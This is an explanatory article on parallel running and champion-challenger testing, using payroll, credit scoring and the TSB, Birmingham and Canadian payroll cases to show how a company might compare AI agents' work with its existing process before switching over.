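# Parallel running in business system conversions, champion-challenger model testing, and their lessons for AI agents

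## What parallel running and champion-challenger testing are

In a parallel run, an organisation puts the same work through an old system and its replacement for a period and compares the outputs, while only one system's output takes effect. Champion-challenger testing is a related practice in lending and fraud control. A bank keeps its current model or decision strategy, the champion, and tests a possible replacement, the challenger, against it, often on a small random share of live cases. Both practices exist because a replacement that passed every test during development can still fail on real work, and a business wants to find that out before it depends on the replacement. Companies considering giving work to AI agents are in much the same position. How much either practice can help them depends on whether anyone can tell, at the time, that a piece of work is right.

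### One payslip and one loan application

An employee earns $20 an hour under a contract with time and a half beyond 40 hours a week, and works 42 hours one week. During a parallel run, the payroll office enters the hours into both systems. The old system calculates gross pay of $860, which is 40 hours at $20 and two at $30. The new one calculates $840 because whoever configured it left out the overtime rule. The employee receives $860 because the office still pays according to the old system. A clerk with the contract and a calculator can work out in a few minutes which figure is right and why the other is wrong.

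The clerk uses the contract, not the old system, to decide which figure is right. If the old system had lacked the overtime rule instead, the same comparison would have revealed an error that had underpaid people for years. If both systems had lacked the rule, their figures would have agreed and the comparison would have missed the error.

A loan application is different because the bank can't look up the correct decision. Many lenders use a scorecard, which adds up points for such things as length of employment, time at the present address and income. The bank refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains how scorecards work. It is a chapter, with text from March 2007, in the credit-card manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. Suppose the cut-off is 200 for both models, and the champion gives an applicant 206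 while the challenger gives 191. The bank would lend if it used the champion and refuse if it used the challenger. Which decision is correct depends on whether the applicant keeps up the payments over the next year or two, and if the bank refuses the loan it will never find out.

### Four ways of replacing a system

Parallel running is one of four standard methods of changeover. Project plans also call it parallel adoption, parallel conversion or shadow running.

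| Method | What the organisation does | What it costs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("big bang") | Stops the old system and starts the new one at a single moment | Least of the four | A fault hits all the work at once, and there is no old system to go back to |
| Phased | Replaces one part at a time | A long transition, with old and new parts having to work together | Parts that need each other's data may fail where old meets new |
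| Pilot | Starts with one site or a small group of users, then extends | Support for two systems while the pilot lasts | A fault hits the pilot site, and other sites may have problems that the pilot never met |
| Parallel | Puts the same work through both systems | Most of the four, since staff do or check much of the work twice | Tired staff make mistakes, and the two sets of records drift apart |

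For the payroll, a direct changeover means paying everyone from the new system this Friday. In a phased changeover, the company might move holiday records first, time sheets a few months later and the pay calculation last. In a pilot, one branch switches while the rest wait. Each method can be sensible, and the phased and pilot methods limit the damage from a fault, but none of them produces a second figure for the same payslip. Under a pilot, the employee with 42 hours would have received $840, and the payroll office would have learned about the overtime rule when the employee reported the problem.

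The extra money pays for that second figure. The extra work is heaviest where the old process is manual, because someone has to key in everything again, whereas two computer systems can often read the same input file. Keeping the old system running also makes it easier to arrange a fallback, which is a tested way of returning work to the old process after cutover. Cutover is the moment when the new system's output starts to take effect. Arranging a fallback still takes work, because an old payroll system that nobody has updated since cutover can't pay people correctly a month later.

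Sometimes a parallel run is impossible, for instance because the two systems cannot share a database or the old one has already broken down. More often, the objection is cost. In the early 2000s, most companies that installed enterprise resource planning systems, the large software suites that join accounts, stock and personnel, chose the direct method despite its risks. Organisations can also combine methods, for instance by running the old and new systems in parallel at a single pilot site.

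### Champion, challenger and their origin in credit

The FDIC's *Glossary* defines champion/challenger strategies, in effect, as ways of testing alternatives against an existing strategy. A model produces a score, and a strategy uses cut-offs and other rules to turn scores into decisions, so a bank can test a new cut-off without changing the model. FICO, the American company behind the best-known credit scores, sells software for these tests. According to FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, each challenger should differ from the champion in a defined and measurable way, such as accepting more or less risk. If a challenger has a new model, a new cut-off and new collection rules, the bank will learn little about which change improved the result.

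A bank can test a challenger in two ways. In silent scoring, the challenger scores live cases, but its scores don't affect any decisions. The applicant above gets the loan based on the champion's score of 206, the bank records the challenger's 191, and a year or two later someone checks how the loan turned out. This closely resembles a parallel run, because each case produces two outputs and only one takes effect. Silent scoring doesn't expose customers to an untried model, but it also yields no repayment record for applicants the champion turned away, even if the challenger scored them well.

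In a live split, the bank randomly assigns each case to either the champion or the challenger for a decision. Taylor's *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control* describes the usual arrangement, in which the challenger handles a small, randomly chosen percentage of transactions. FICO puts the challenger's share at under 10%, which limits the harm if the challenger performs badly. Each applicant receives only one decision, so the bank can't compare the two strategies' decisions on the same applicant. Instead, it compares what later happens to the two groups of customers. Random assignment makes that comparison fair, because otherwise one strategy might have been given safer customers.

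The practice developed in consumer credit. Cohen's company history, *Fair, Isaac and Company*, traces how statistics displaced the personal judgement that credit analysts relied on in the 1950s. In 1956 William Fair, a mathematician, and Earl Isaac, an engineer, founded the firm that became FICO, and they introduced their first scoring system two years later. In 1978 the firm brought out behaviour scoring, which rates existing cardholders by how they use and repay their accounts. An "adaptive control system" followed between 1984 and 1986. FICO describes TRIAD, its product for managing credit customers, as an adaptive control system and dates it to the mid-1980s. This is a vendor's account of its own history, but it is consistent with Cohen's dates.

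Champion-challenger testing suited card accounts well because a bank repeatedly makes decisions about the same customers' credit limits, authorisations and overdue payments, and has enough accounts to set some aside for a trial. The FDIC wrote that by 2007 many large banks used TRIAD or a similar system, while smaller banks might lack the capital or infrastructure for one.

A contest at GE Capital, then a large card lender, worked like a champion-challenger test, though its organisers may not have called it that. *The Quiet Revolution in Debt Collection* (Hyde, 2017) reports that in 1989 the company's researchers challenged its collections managers to recover more from overdue accounts than a computer model could. The model, PAYMENT, chose a recorded message, a live call or no action for each client. The managers handled one set of accounts as they saw fit, and the model directed the work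 on another. After a few months the model was 7% ahead in recovered debt, and about 9% ahead once the researchers counted the calls it had saved. Large sums were at stake, since the collections division spent $150 million in 1990 and recovered only about 60% of delinquent balances.

Hyde does not explain how GE Capital divided the accounts, and easier debtors alone could produce a lead of 7%. *Managing Consumer Credit Delinquency in the US Economy*, the developers' own paper, refers to "statistically designed programs" for measuring how well collection methods worked, which suggests the measurement was generally careful but doesn't show how this contest was arranged. Either way, no manager could have shown that a particular phone call was the correct choice before the money came in.

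### Answers now and answers later

A payroll office can check a payslip the day it is issued, because correct pay follows from rules and facts the employer already has. A loan decision has a long outcome delay, the time between the decision and the evidence of whether it was right. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gives prediction periods of six months to two years for scoring models. FICO scores rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months.

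Lenders do get earlier signs of how a new scorecard is performing. *This house believes that Credit Scoring methods and applications are stuck* (Hinder, Groom and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper with text from about 2009, is a debate over whether the field had advanced since the 1980s. Hinder, who thought it had hardly moved, complained about lenders that wait a full twelve months before checking a new scorecard's performance. He thought four to six months of outcomes were enough to show whether it performs as expected. He also pointed out that this wait adds to an earlier delay, because the builders of a scorecard need loans old enough to have gone well or badly, and then need months to develop and install it. A lender that waits another year before checking ends up relying on data about two and a half years old.

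Even after the wait, a loan's outcome is harder to judge than a payslip. Someone has to decide what counts as failure, and the OCC notes that the definition of a "bad" account varies, though it usually involves payments more than 60 or 90 days late. A scorecard also has to be judged over thousands of loans, because a single result proves very little. In an illustrative table in the same handbook, 20% of the borrowers with the lowest scores fall behind at some point, against 1% of those with the highest, so a low scorer who pays on time or an occasional high scorer who doesn't is no sign of a faulty model. The evidence usually covers only the loans that the bank granted, so lenders have to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved.

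When two payroll systems disagree about the same hours under the same contract, at least one of them is wrong, but two scoring models may disagree without either being wrong. The FDIC uses the term "benchmarking" for checking a model against an alternative prediction before the outcomes are known. It says a gap between the two does not necessarily show an error in the model, since the data or the methods may differ, but it still expects examiners to ask whether management looked into the cause.

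Parallel running can be useful in loan departments as well as payroll departments. Adding up an applicant's points is arithmetic, so a bank that moves an unchanged scorecard to new software can run the old and new software in parallel and expect identical scores. Any mismatch is a fault for someone to trace. To judge whether the points were well chosen, the bank has to look at how loans turn out. Bank supervisors expect lenders to check both the calculation and the choice of points.

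### Where AI agents fit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act through software tools. For example, it might open a supplier's invoice, look up the order in the company's records, and then approve the payment or write to the supplier. A company can give an agent work of either kind.

Matching an invoice is similar to the payroll case. Say a supplier bills for 100 boxes at $12 each. The purchase order matches the bill, but the warehouse record shows that only 90 boxes arrived. If the company pays only for goods it has received, it owes $1,080 for now, and anyone with the three documents can show that an agent that approves $1,200 is wrong. The company can compare the agent's results with those of its present process item by item and settle every difference immediately.

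Complaints are different because more than one response may fall within company policy. Suppose a birthday present arrives four days late and the customer writes in, angry. One experienced employee refunds the delivery charge, a colleague would have sent a voucher, and the agent proposes a full refund with an apology. If all three are within policy, the difference between the agent and the employee is not evidence against the agent. Better evidence comes later, from whether such customers complain again or keep buying, and from how much the company gives away over a few thousand settlements. As with the refused loan, part of the record will always be missing, because the company can't see how a customer who got a refund would have reacted to a voucher.

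Most real tasks mix the two. The agent that handles the complaint must still find the right order, keep the refund within its limit and state the delivery date correctly, and a supervisor can check each of those immediately. Invoice work also requires judgement, such as deciding whether a discrepancy of a few cents is worth a letter to the supplier. It therefore makes more sense to classify the steps of a job, rather than the agents, by whether the answer to each step is available now, later or never.

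A company planning such a test must decide how long to run the old and new processes together, how to treat differences between them, and when to switch. For the invoices, the run must last long enough to include the awkward cases. Someone can find the cause of every difference, and the company can base its decision to switch largely on the error count. For the complaints, the run must last long enough for customers to react. The company must also decide beforehand which differences it will accept as equally good and what results, over how many cases, would justify switching.

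## Choosing how the old and new systems will be compared

Before counting errors, the organisation has to decide what work the new system will do during the test and who will be affected. The four main options, from least to most realistic, are a replay of a past period, a live parallel run with the new output withheld, double entry by staff, and a pilot or first wave of real users. Most projects need more than one, and a replay is a sensible start because it is cheap and can't harm anyone.

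### From replay to real users

A replay runs the new system on the inputs of a past period whose results are already known. A payroll office might load March's hours, rates and tax codes and compare the new payslips with those it issued in March. Nobody is waiting for the results, so the office can run March again each time someone corrects a fault, and it can pick awkward months, such as the one with the annual bonus. A replay would catch a missing overtime rule, but it would not test how the office copes with untidy inputs, because March's file holds the corrected hours and not the time sheet that arrived two days late. The file may also contain facts that nobody knew at the time. If an employee resigned on 28 March and the office reloads today's staff records, the new system may treat her as a leaver from the start of the month. Testers have to restore the records as they stood when the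 original payroll was run.

A live parallel run with the new output withheld tests whether the late time sheet reaches the new system and whether the calculation finishes before payday. The organisation pays for a second working system and a copy of every data feed, and its staff have to investigate differences during an ordinary working month. The run doesn't test what happens after the output leaves the system. The new payroll's payment file never goes to the bank, so the office won't learn whether the bank would reject its format.

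In double entry, staff key each item into both systems. The office learns whether a clerk can work out where to enter half a day's unpaid leave, and how long it takes. The labour is expensive. A clerk who spends five hours a day entering 60 time sheets would need ten hours to enter them twice, so the office must hire temporary staff or enter only a sample twice. The comparison also misses errors that are entered in both systems. If the clerk misreads 42 hours as 24 and types 24 into both, the payslips will agree. And a clerk who knows that the new entry doesn't count may copy a puzzling figure from the old screen instead of asking about it.

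Only a pilot or one wave of a phased rollout shows what happens when people depend on the new system's output. In payroll, for example, the bank accepts or rejects the payment file, and employees call about payslips they can't understand. But the old system produces no second payslip to compare, and the results apply only to work like the pilot's. A pilot at a branch with 40 salaried staff is weak evidence of how the system will handle 2,000 hourly workers on rotating shifts.

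### Why banks and stock systems resist a full comparison

Payroll suits a parallel run because the new system's output has almost no influence on its later inputs. An employee's hours next month will be the same whether the new system calculated this month's pay as $840 or $860. The office can therefore run the new system for three months without issuing its payslips and still have three months of valid comparisons. The exception is running totals, such as tax paid so far this year, where an error carries over each month until someone corrects it.

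A core banking system, the software that holds a bank's accounts and processes its payments, is different because its decisions affect what customers do next. Suppose a customer has £100, and a £50 card payment and an £80 rent payment arrive on the same day. The old system takes the card payment first and returns the rent unpaid. The new one would have paid the rent and declined the card. Only the old system's decision takes effect, so the next day the customer, having heard from the landlord, pays in £60. The old system now shows £110 and the new one £80. But if the rent had gone through, the customer would have had no reason to pay in the £60. From then on, the new system's balances and overdraft fees no longer show what would have happened if it had been running the account.

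The new system also cannot send its payments as a test, because a second instruction for the same payment would take the money twice. A run that withholds the new system's payments therefore leaves its links to the payment networks untested.

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software has the same difficulty with goods. Say a warehouse is down to 40 pumps on Monday. The old system orders 50 more, while the new one would have ordered 200. Fifty pumps arrive. The new system still lists another 150 as on order, although nobody ordered them, so Monday's difference leads to a second one on Tuesday, when the new system holds back its next order.

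Testers can limit how far differences spread by copying the old system's balances and stock levels into the new one every night. Each day's differences then come from that day's work, so testers can trace them. But the nightly copy also erases the accumulated effects of the new system's decisions. If an ordering rule bought two pumps too many each day, the daily comparison would show only a small difference, but in live use the surplus could reach 130 pumps over a quarter with 65 working days.

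Banks and manufacturers therefore break the comparison into smaller tests, each of which answers part of the question.

| Substitute | What the organisation does | What it can find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial migration | Copies the old data into the new system, then discards the copy | Data that don't fit, and a transfer too slow for the time available | Whether the new system can do a day's work with the data |
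| Balance reconciliation | Compares accounts or stock totals before and after the transfer | Lost, duplicated or altered records | Faults in anything except the stored figures |
| Load test | Sends simulated traffic at the volume it expects | Slow responses and too little capacity | Faults in equipment or settings that the test didn't use |
| Staff-account pilot | Lets employees use the new system for their own accounts | Faults in everyday use, reported by patient users | High volumes, and products that few staff hold |
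| Migration in waves | Moves customers or functions one group at a time | Faults in real use while few people depend on the system | Later groups, if their needs are more complicated |

### TSB's rehearsals

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, used some form of all five before April 2018 and still put into service a platform that wasn't ready. The fullest account is the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of UK banks. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using the group's computer platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of its own platform, Proteo, expecting the move to save about £160 million a year.

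Sabadell had already moved seven banks onto Proteo, and its standard method was to transfer all of a bank's data in one weekend. TSB largely adopted this method. Moving in stages between platforms run by two companies would have been difficult and expensive, and TSB believed Lloyds was against it. TSB also thought a single move would be easier on customers. If it had moved savings accounts in one month and mortgages in another, customers with both would no longer have seen them in one place. TSB did move some functions earlier, including the mobile app, cash machines, mortgage sales and the Faster Payments service for instant transfers.

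These were reasonable arguments, but Sabadell's past success was weak evidence of how TSB's migration would go. According to 2015 papers for TSB's board, earlier migrations had either moved data to a platform already in use or created a platform with little change in what it did. TSB was moving to a newly built platform with many new parts. It would also have almost no way to return to Lloyds's platform after the migration weekend, so it had to rely on the rehearsals more than usual.

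The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB commissioned to investigate, accepted that a single move is the fastest, cheapest and least complex option. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes the firm's criticism that TSB gave too little thought to the risks and that the board never saw the full range of alternatives. Moving in waves would also have had risks. In March 2018, the Prudential Regulation Authority warned that moving a smaller part of the bank in April or May could create more opportunities for outages.

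TSB rehearsed the data transfer thoroughly, with repeated trial migrations and then dress rehearsals on the timetable of the real weekend. Staff tested the new functions with invented data and then with real data copied from Lloyds. In a pilot, employees first followed a script and then used the platform as they liked. In its own account of the migration, TSB (2019) reports nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events, and more than 1,600 employees in the pilot.

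The functional testing ran late. TSB had chosen its first date, 5 November 2017, by working backwards from a deadline. That September, outside consultants used the pace of the previous five months to calculate that staff would need 33 weeks to pass every user test, or 23 weeks, until the end of February 2018, to pass a reduced set of 38,848. Under its revised plan, TSB expected to finish nearly all of a slightly larger set of 39,278 by the end of 2017, but the tests ran into April 2018.

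To keep the April date, TSB gave up three safeguards from its own plan. It ran more tests at the same time than it had intended, and it started dress rehearsals without first completing a clean trial migration. It also dropped the separate period for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check whether later software changes have broken anything, though it did some regression testing within other tests.

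The most important omission was TSB's failure to load-test its two data centres together. The centres were to run at the same time and share the customers between them, and TSB had planned to test both under heavy simulated traffic. But it had no separate copy of the platform to test on, and the live one was already running the cash machines, so testing both centres would have put the machines out of service for three or four hours. On 28 February 2018 the testing committee chose to do the full test anyway. TSB later accepted a proposal from SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that built the platform, to test only one centre. Managers made the change informally and did not document it, because they considered it a purely technical matter. They reasoned that if one centre could carry the load, two identical centres would carry it easily.

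But two centres working together need a device that keeps sending each customer's requests to the same centre. Suppliers had misconfigured that device and a component that checks customers' credentials. A customer could log in through one centre and have the next request go to the other, which had no record of the login. The customer then saw a message that the session had expired. The fault couldn't appear with only one centre running, because every request went there.

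The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks' conduct towards customers, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the full test would probably have found this problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority was more cautious, calling the omission a lost opportunity to identify some of the configuration faults. TSB stressed that the two centres had been inconsistent in places, although the specification required them to be identical. That explains how the fault arose, but it is also a reason to run the test, because TSB had cancelled it on the assumption that the centres were identical.

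Neither the pilot nor the early services filled the gap. The pilot included about one employee for every 3,000 TSB customers, and Slaughter and May concluded that TSB had not tried the platform in live use on a large enough scale to reveal the problems. The services that went live early were technically simpler than the later ones, but they still had incidents. An internal report in October 2017 traced some of these to faults that testing had missed, including configuration errors, and found that recovery was too slow. TSB was reassured because it expected the platform to have matured by the main migration.

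### What went wrong and what the balances showed

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB transferred every customer account correctly "to the penny", but many customers couldn't get access to their money. People who couldn't log in telephoned, and when the phone lines couldn't cope they went to the branches, where other systems were failing. The problems affected all 550 branches. Up to 1.9 million customers were unable to bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Fraudsters took advantage, and their attacks peaked at 70 times the normal level.

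The Financial Conduct Authority counted 225,492 complaints up to April 2019 and £32.7 million in redress, and says TSB returned to normal business on 10 December 2018. QA Financial puts the total cost at an estimated £330 million and the bank's loss for the year at £105.4 million. According to the Bank of England, the 2022 fines totalled £48.65 million, with £29.75 million from the Financial Conduct Authority and £18.9 million from the Prudential Regulation Authority.

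A bank needs to reconcile its balances, and TSB's trouble would have been far worse if money had also gone missing. But matching balances could not reveal a fault in how customers accessed them. Before choosing substitutes, a bank can list the ways the new service could fail and the test that would expose each one. Once TSB's managers changed the load test, they would have had no test to list for "the two centres don't work together under load".

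IBM, which TSB brought in to help with the repairs, described a slower method it had used with another financial organisation. The two companies ran several trial migrations, reversed each one and corrected the faults. They then opened the new platform to project members, staff, selected groups of customers and new customers in general, and moved existing customers last. TSB would have needed Lloyds's cooperation for longer, and might not have got it on acceptable terms. But new customers have no old data to transfer, so starting with them lets a bank learn whether the platform works before it adds the risk of migration.

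### Birmingham's finance system

At Birmingham City Council, the data were poor and the staff weren't equipped to judge the result. In April 2022 the council replaced a heavily customised ERP system from SAP with Oracle's cloud software for finance and personnel work. The council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) announced the findings of its auditors, Grant Thornton, who had used a legal power to report on the project in the public interest.

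Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* describes multiple red flags before the go-live. Computer Weekly reported that when councillors asked at a meeting why the council had gone ahead with many areas of the project incomplete, the auditor Mark Stocks answered that there had been "an optimism bias". Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation* describes a manager's notes indicating that people in the council knew before April 2022 of a flaw that later disrupted daily work.

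Council officers were ill-equipped to test whether the software was ready, according to The Stack, and the council has since described the "poor quality of data uploaded into the new solution" as a major failing. A full parallel run may be impractical for an ERP system, but a council can still check its accounts in two ways. Staff can load the balances and unpaid invoices from the end of a finished month and match them with the old ledger. They can also replay that month's receipts and payments to see whether the new system produces the same closing accounts. Neither check requires the council to pay a supplier twice. Both would probably have exposed bad data, provided that the people reading the results knew what a correct ledger looked like and had the authority to stop the conversion.

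Instead, the council could not adequately control its finances throughout 2022/23 and 2023/24 and into 2024/25, according to Grant Thornton, as quoted by Local Government Lawyer. The project's original budget was £19 million. *IT woes to cost Birmingham City Council more than £90m* (Eichler, 2025) reports that the auditors estimated the overspend at £90 million or more. Some estimates in Computing put the total cost as high as £200 million.

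Birmingham has been reimplementing the system. In February 2025 the auditors did not expect the council to have a working finance system before 2026. The council set a new budget in June 2025 and later said the work was still within it, with £1.88 million a year going on Oracle licences and cloud costs, as The Stack reports. At that point it was still cleaning up its balance sheet. The job is harder than it would have been in 2022, because the old ledger is a reference only up to the day the council stopped keeping it.

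### When an agent's action would have changed the next step

An AI agent is more like the bank and the warehouse than the payroll, because many of its actions affect what it has to deal with next. In the earlier example, a supplier bills for 100 boxes at $12 when only 90 have arrived. The clerk telephones, learns that the other ten are on a van, and holds the invoice until Thursday. In a withheld run, the agent reads the same documents and writes an email asking for a $120 credit note, but nobody sends it. The supplier might have agreed, argued, or explained about the van, but the company's records contain only the answer to the clerk's call. A checker can therefore tell whether the email had the right supplier and amount, but not how the agent would have handled the reply.

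Steps that only read information don't cause this problem. The agent can actually look up the order and the delivery record without changing anything, so the comparison remains valid until the first action that would have changed something. In routine invoice matching, the comparison may cover nearly the whole job, but in a complaint it may be valid only up to the first reply to the customer.

In a long task, even a small rate of disagreement removes much of the evidence. Suppose a task involves ten actions that affect what follows, and at each one the agent has a 95% chance of choosing what the clerk chose. If the chances are independent, the agent matches the clerk all ten times in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of cases. In the other 40%, the agent departs from the record at some point, so the record can't show how the case would have ended. These cases include the agent's worst mistakes as well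 as those where its choice was as good as the clerk's or better.

Testers can reset an agent after each difference, just as they reset stock levels every night. They show it the case as the clerk left it and ask for the next action, so they can judge all ten steps. However, the agent never has to work from its own mistakes. If it picks the wrong order number at step two, the testers record one error and correct it. In real use, the agent might have carried the wrong number through the remaining eight steps and paid the wrong supplier.

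To see whole sequences, the company can build a test copy of its systems and have a person or program play the supplier, so that the agent has to deal with replies to its emails. The test's value depends on how closely the copy resembles real work, as it did with TSB's load test. If the pretend supplier always answers politely in one line, the test won't show how the agent handles a supplier who sends a corrected invoice under a new number and leaves the old one open.

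The remaining evidence has to come from a small wave of real cases. An employee can approve each action before it takes effect, which limits the harm while letting real suppliers respond to what the agent wrote. If the employee rewrites an email, the rest of that case follows from the employee's choice, so the company should count such cases separately. The wave also needs to include some disputed and part-delivered invoices, because handling only simple bills would show little about how the agent handles difficult ones, just as TSB's cash machines showed little about the rest of the bank.

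## Comparing the outputs and explaining the differences

Once both systems have processed the same work, someone has to reconcile the outputs, which means matching them item by item and finding the cause of every difference that matters. Payroll is the clearest example, and most of the steps also suit work done by AI agents.

### A payroll comparison from start to sign-off

For example, at a company that pays 10,000 people a total of $30 million a month, the payroll office would first choose a period to compare. March would be a good choice if it included overtime, sick leave, new starters and leavers.

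The office then freezes the inputs by copying everything that went into March's pay as it stood at the old system's cut-off, including hours, pay rates, tax codes and the running totals for the year. If the old system stopped accepting time sheets at noon on 25 March and the new one reads the live records that evening, the new one will include every time sheet that managers approved in the afternoon. The office must also leave the new system's settings alone during the run, or nobody will know which settings produced which payslip.

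Loading the employee data can cause more trouble than the pay calculation. Canada's government is replacing Phoenix, the system that pays its public servants, with commercial software called Dayforce. Arianne Reza, deputy minister of the department in charge of federal pay, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the personnel systems feeding Phoenix use different date formats, and that inconsistent start dates caused many of its problems (*Evidence*, 2026). If a program reads a start date of 04/05 as 5 April when the record means 4 May, the employee is credited with about a month of extra service.

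The Government of Canada's *Human Capital Management Feasibility Report* describes another mistake. Staff working on Dayforce mapped the old data to the new system before it was reconfigured, and data quality suffered. The report recommends checking the old data for faults before the move and checking it again after the supplier converts it. The payroll office can make simple checks before it calculates any pay, such as counting employees and adding up their annual salaries. If the old system holds 10,000 people and the new one 9,994, the office can look for the missing six at this stage.

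The office now runs the new payroll from start to finish without correcting anything by hand. It also needs to know where clerks adjusted the old results. If a clerk added $75 to a payslip because the old system can't handle a certain allowance, the new system should produce the $75 by itself. The office should therefore compare the new payslip with the one the employee actually received.

Next, a program matches the results by employee and pay element. A pay element is one line of a payslip, such as basic pay, overtime or income tax. The two systems may use different codes, so the office needs a table showing, for example, that two old overtime codes correspond to one new code. The program must also list every employee and pay element that appears in only one system. If it compares only matching pairs, it will miss an employee who was left out of the new payroll and would not have been paid.

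Staff then classify the differences by cause, correct the causes that lie in the new system or its data, and run the whole payroll again. The rerun has to include people whose pay already matched, because a correction for one group can make another group's pay wrong. Suppose 300 people are missing overtime, and someone fixes this by paying time and a half for every hour beyond 40 in a week. The 300 payslips now match, but 50 shift workers, whose contracts average their hours over four weeks, start receiving overtime they haven't earned.

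At sign-off, the payroll manager approves a list of the remaining differences, which gives the cause of each difference, the evidence for that cause and the person who will deal with the difference. By signing, the manager accepts the explanations for that period but does not yet decide to switch systems.

### Six causes of difference

Most payroll differences have one of six causes. The examples below again use an employee who earns $20 an hour.

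| Cause | Example | How the office can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Data conversion | The new system has the wrong start date and pays a long-service allowance a month early | Compare the converted record with the original |
| Configuration | Someone left out the overtime rule, so 42 hours produce $840 instead of $860 | Check that the data are right, then compare the settings with the contract |
| Missing input | A time sheet for six hours never reached the new system, which pays $120 too little | Look for the time sheet in both input files |
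| Timing | The new system pays a rise this month, while the old one will pay it as arrears next month | Add up both months and see whether the totals agree |
| Intended rule change | The company will stop rounding to the quarter-hour, so 40 hours and 7 minutes earn $802.33 instead of $800 | Calculate what the approved change should do and compare the amounts |
| Error in the old system | The old system still pays a $35 allowance that ended in January | Check the contract and the date |

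The cause of a difference determines who has to act. A configuration error will recur every month until someone corrects it. A missing time sheet may be a result of how the test was run, or it may mean that the link between the time clocks and the new payroll doesn't work, so the office has to find out why it didn't arrive.

Staff who are behind schedule may be tempted to attribute difficult cases to timing or to an error in the old system, because neither gives them anything to fix in the new one. The office can guard against this by treating a difference as unexplained until someone has made the check in the last column. The explanation also has to cover the full amount. If the new rounding rule should add $2.33 and the payslips differ by $12.33, $10 is still unexplained.

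A single cause often changes several lines of a payslip. If a missing rule cuts an employee's overtime pay by $20, tax and net pay also fall, and perhaps the pension contribution, so one cause can produce four differences. Staff should look for differences line by line, but the number of separate causes is a better guide to how much work is left than the number of differences.

### Why matching totals are not enough

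Suppose the new system overpays 200 of the company's employees by $150 each and underpays another 200 by $149 each. The overpayments come to $30,000 and the underpayments to $29,800, so the two payroll totals differ by only $200, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of a $30 million payroll. Yet 400 people, 4% of the workforce, have the wrong pay. Adding up the differences without letting overpayments cancel underpayments gives $59,800.

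Errors can also cancel out within a payslip. If the new system records a $90 shift allowance as basic pay, gross pay will be correct this month. When the company later raises basic pay by 3%, the system will overpay the employee by $2.70.

The office therefore needs several tolerances, which are the sizes or rates of difference it decides in advance to accept. It might require basic pay to match to the cent but allow income tax to differ by up to two cents, because the systems may round at different steps. It might also allow each person's net pay to differ by up to $1 and the whole payroll by up to $500.

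The 400 wrong payslips would pass the test for the whole payroll but fail the test for each person. If the new system instead underpays everyone by 90 cents a month, every employee is within the $1 tolerance, but the total is $9,000 short each month, or $108,000 over a year. The office would catch that error only by checking the total.

Each pay element also needs its own match rate. If a company has 10,000 employees and the new system gets the pay wrong only for the 30 on parental leave, 99.7% of employees still match. That overall rate may look good even though the system can't handle parental leave.

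A target must also specify whether it applies to lines or employees. If each payslip has 24 lines and each line has an independent 98% chance of matching, the whole payslip would match for only about 62% of employees (0.98²⁴). Real differences tend to cluster on the same payslips, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 98%.

The office should set all of these limits before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to set each one just above the largest difference it found.

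### Canada's comparison of Dayforce with Phoenix

The Government of Canada acknowledges that Phoenix went live in 2016 after testing that later reviews found inadequate. It has since compared Dayforce with Phoenix in several rounds but has published detailed results for only one.

Shared Services Canada's *Next Generation Human Resources and Pay Final Findings Report* (2024) covers tests that ended in May 2023. The team compared 58,098 pay lines for 2,371 employees of Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for culture. The lines included earnings, deductions, taxes and garnishments, which are sums withheld from pay to settle a debt. The two systems matched to within $1 on 52% of the lines.

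The team had expected another 6% to differ, because the test data left out some time sheets and older records. It called the remaining 42% "explainable" and reported that it had investigated and explained every difference. Problems with converted, misinterpreted or missing data accounted for 39% of the issues it investigated. Ceridian, as Dayforce's supplier was then called, resolved 28% of the issues by changing the configuration.

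A match rate of 52% does not mean that Dayforce would have paid half of these employees wrongly, because each employee had about 25 lines and a single missing time sheet could affect several of them. Many of the differences also arose from the way the team had set up the test. But "explainable" is a generous label, since it covers errors in Dayforce's configuration as well as faults in the test data. The published percentages for causes are shares of issues rather than lines, so they don't show how much of the mismatch each cause produced.

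More seriously, the team didn't repeat the parallel run after Ceridian changed the configuration, although it included the changes in later tests of other kinds. The best evidence for an explanation is that the difference disappears when someone corrects the supposed cause. Without a rerun, the team couldn't show that the differences in these payslips had disappeared. It also couldn't tell whether the changes had created differences in any of the roughly 30,000 lines that already matched.

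In 2024–25, the government ran pay in both systems at the same time for two departments as part of a feasibility project. The departments were Shared Services Canada and Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll. The feasibility report gives no match rate for these runs and no breakdown of the differences. It does report that nine of the eleven files Dayforce sends to other systems after a pay run met the government's requirements, and that two pension files did not. These files are worth comparing too, because an employee can have a correct payslip and a wrong pension record.

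Two other figures from the project are easy to mistake for match rates. The Hill Times' *Feds eye March decision on replacing problem-plagued Phoenix payroll system* reported an 88% success rate in a test of 1,000 different transactions, which is not the same as agreement with Phoenix. The feasibility report's 90.7% for system quality is a weighted score of the project teams' own measures of their work.

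The next round, cycle 1, began on 21 November 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), a quarterly progress report, its aims were to set up the testing process, confirm that the data were ready, and compare gross and net pay for the same employees and pay periods. The government promised a report on the results by 31 March 2026. It planned cycle 2 for 20 April to 30 June 2026, with more employees and more complicated tests.

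The government's public updates up to August 2026 don't give a match rate or list the causes of the differences for either cycle. The quarterly report states that parallel testing "helped confirm Dayforce calculates pay correctly" but gives no supporting figures. It also says that a first payroll in Dayforce showed where adjustments were needed, but doesn't describe them.

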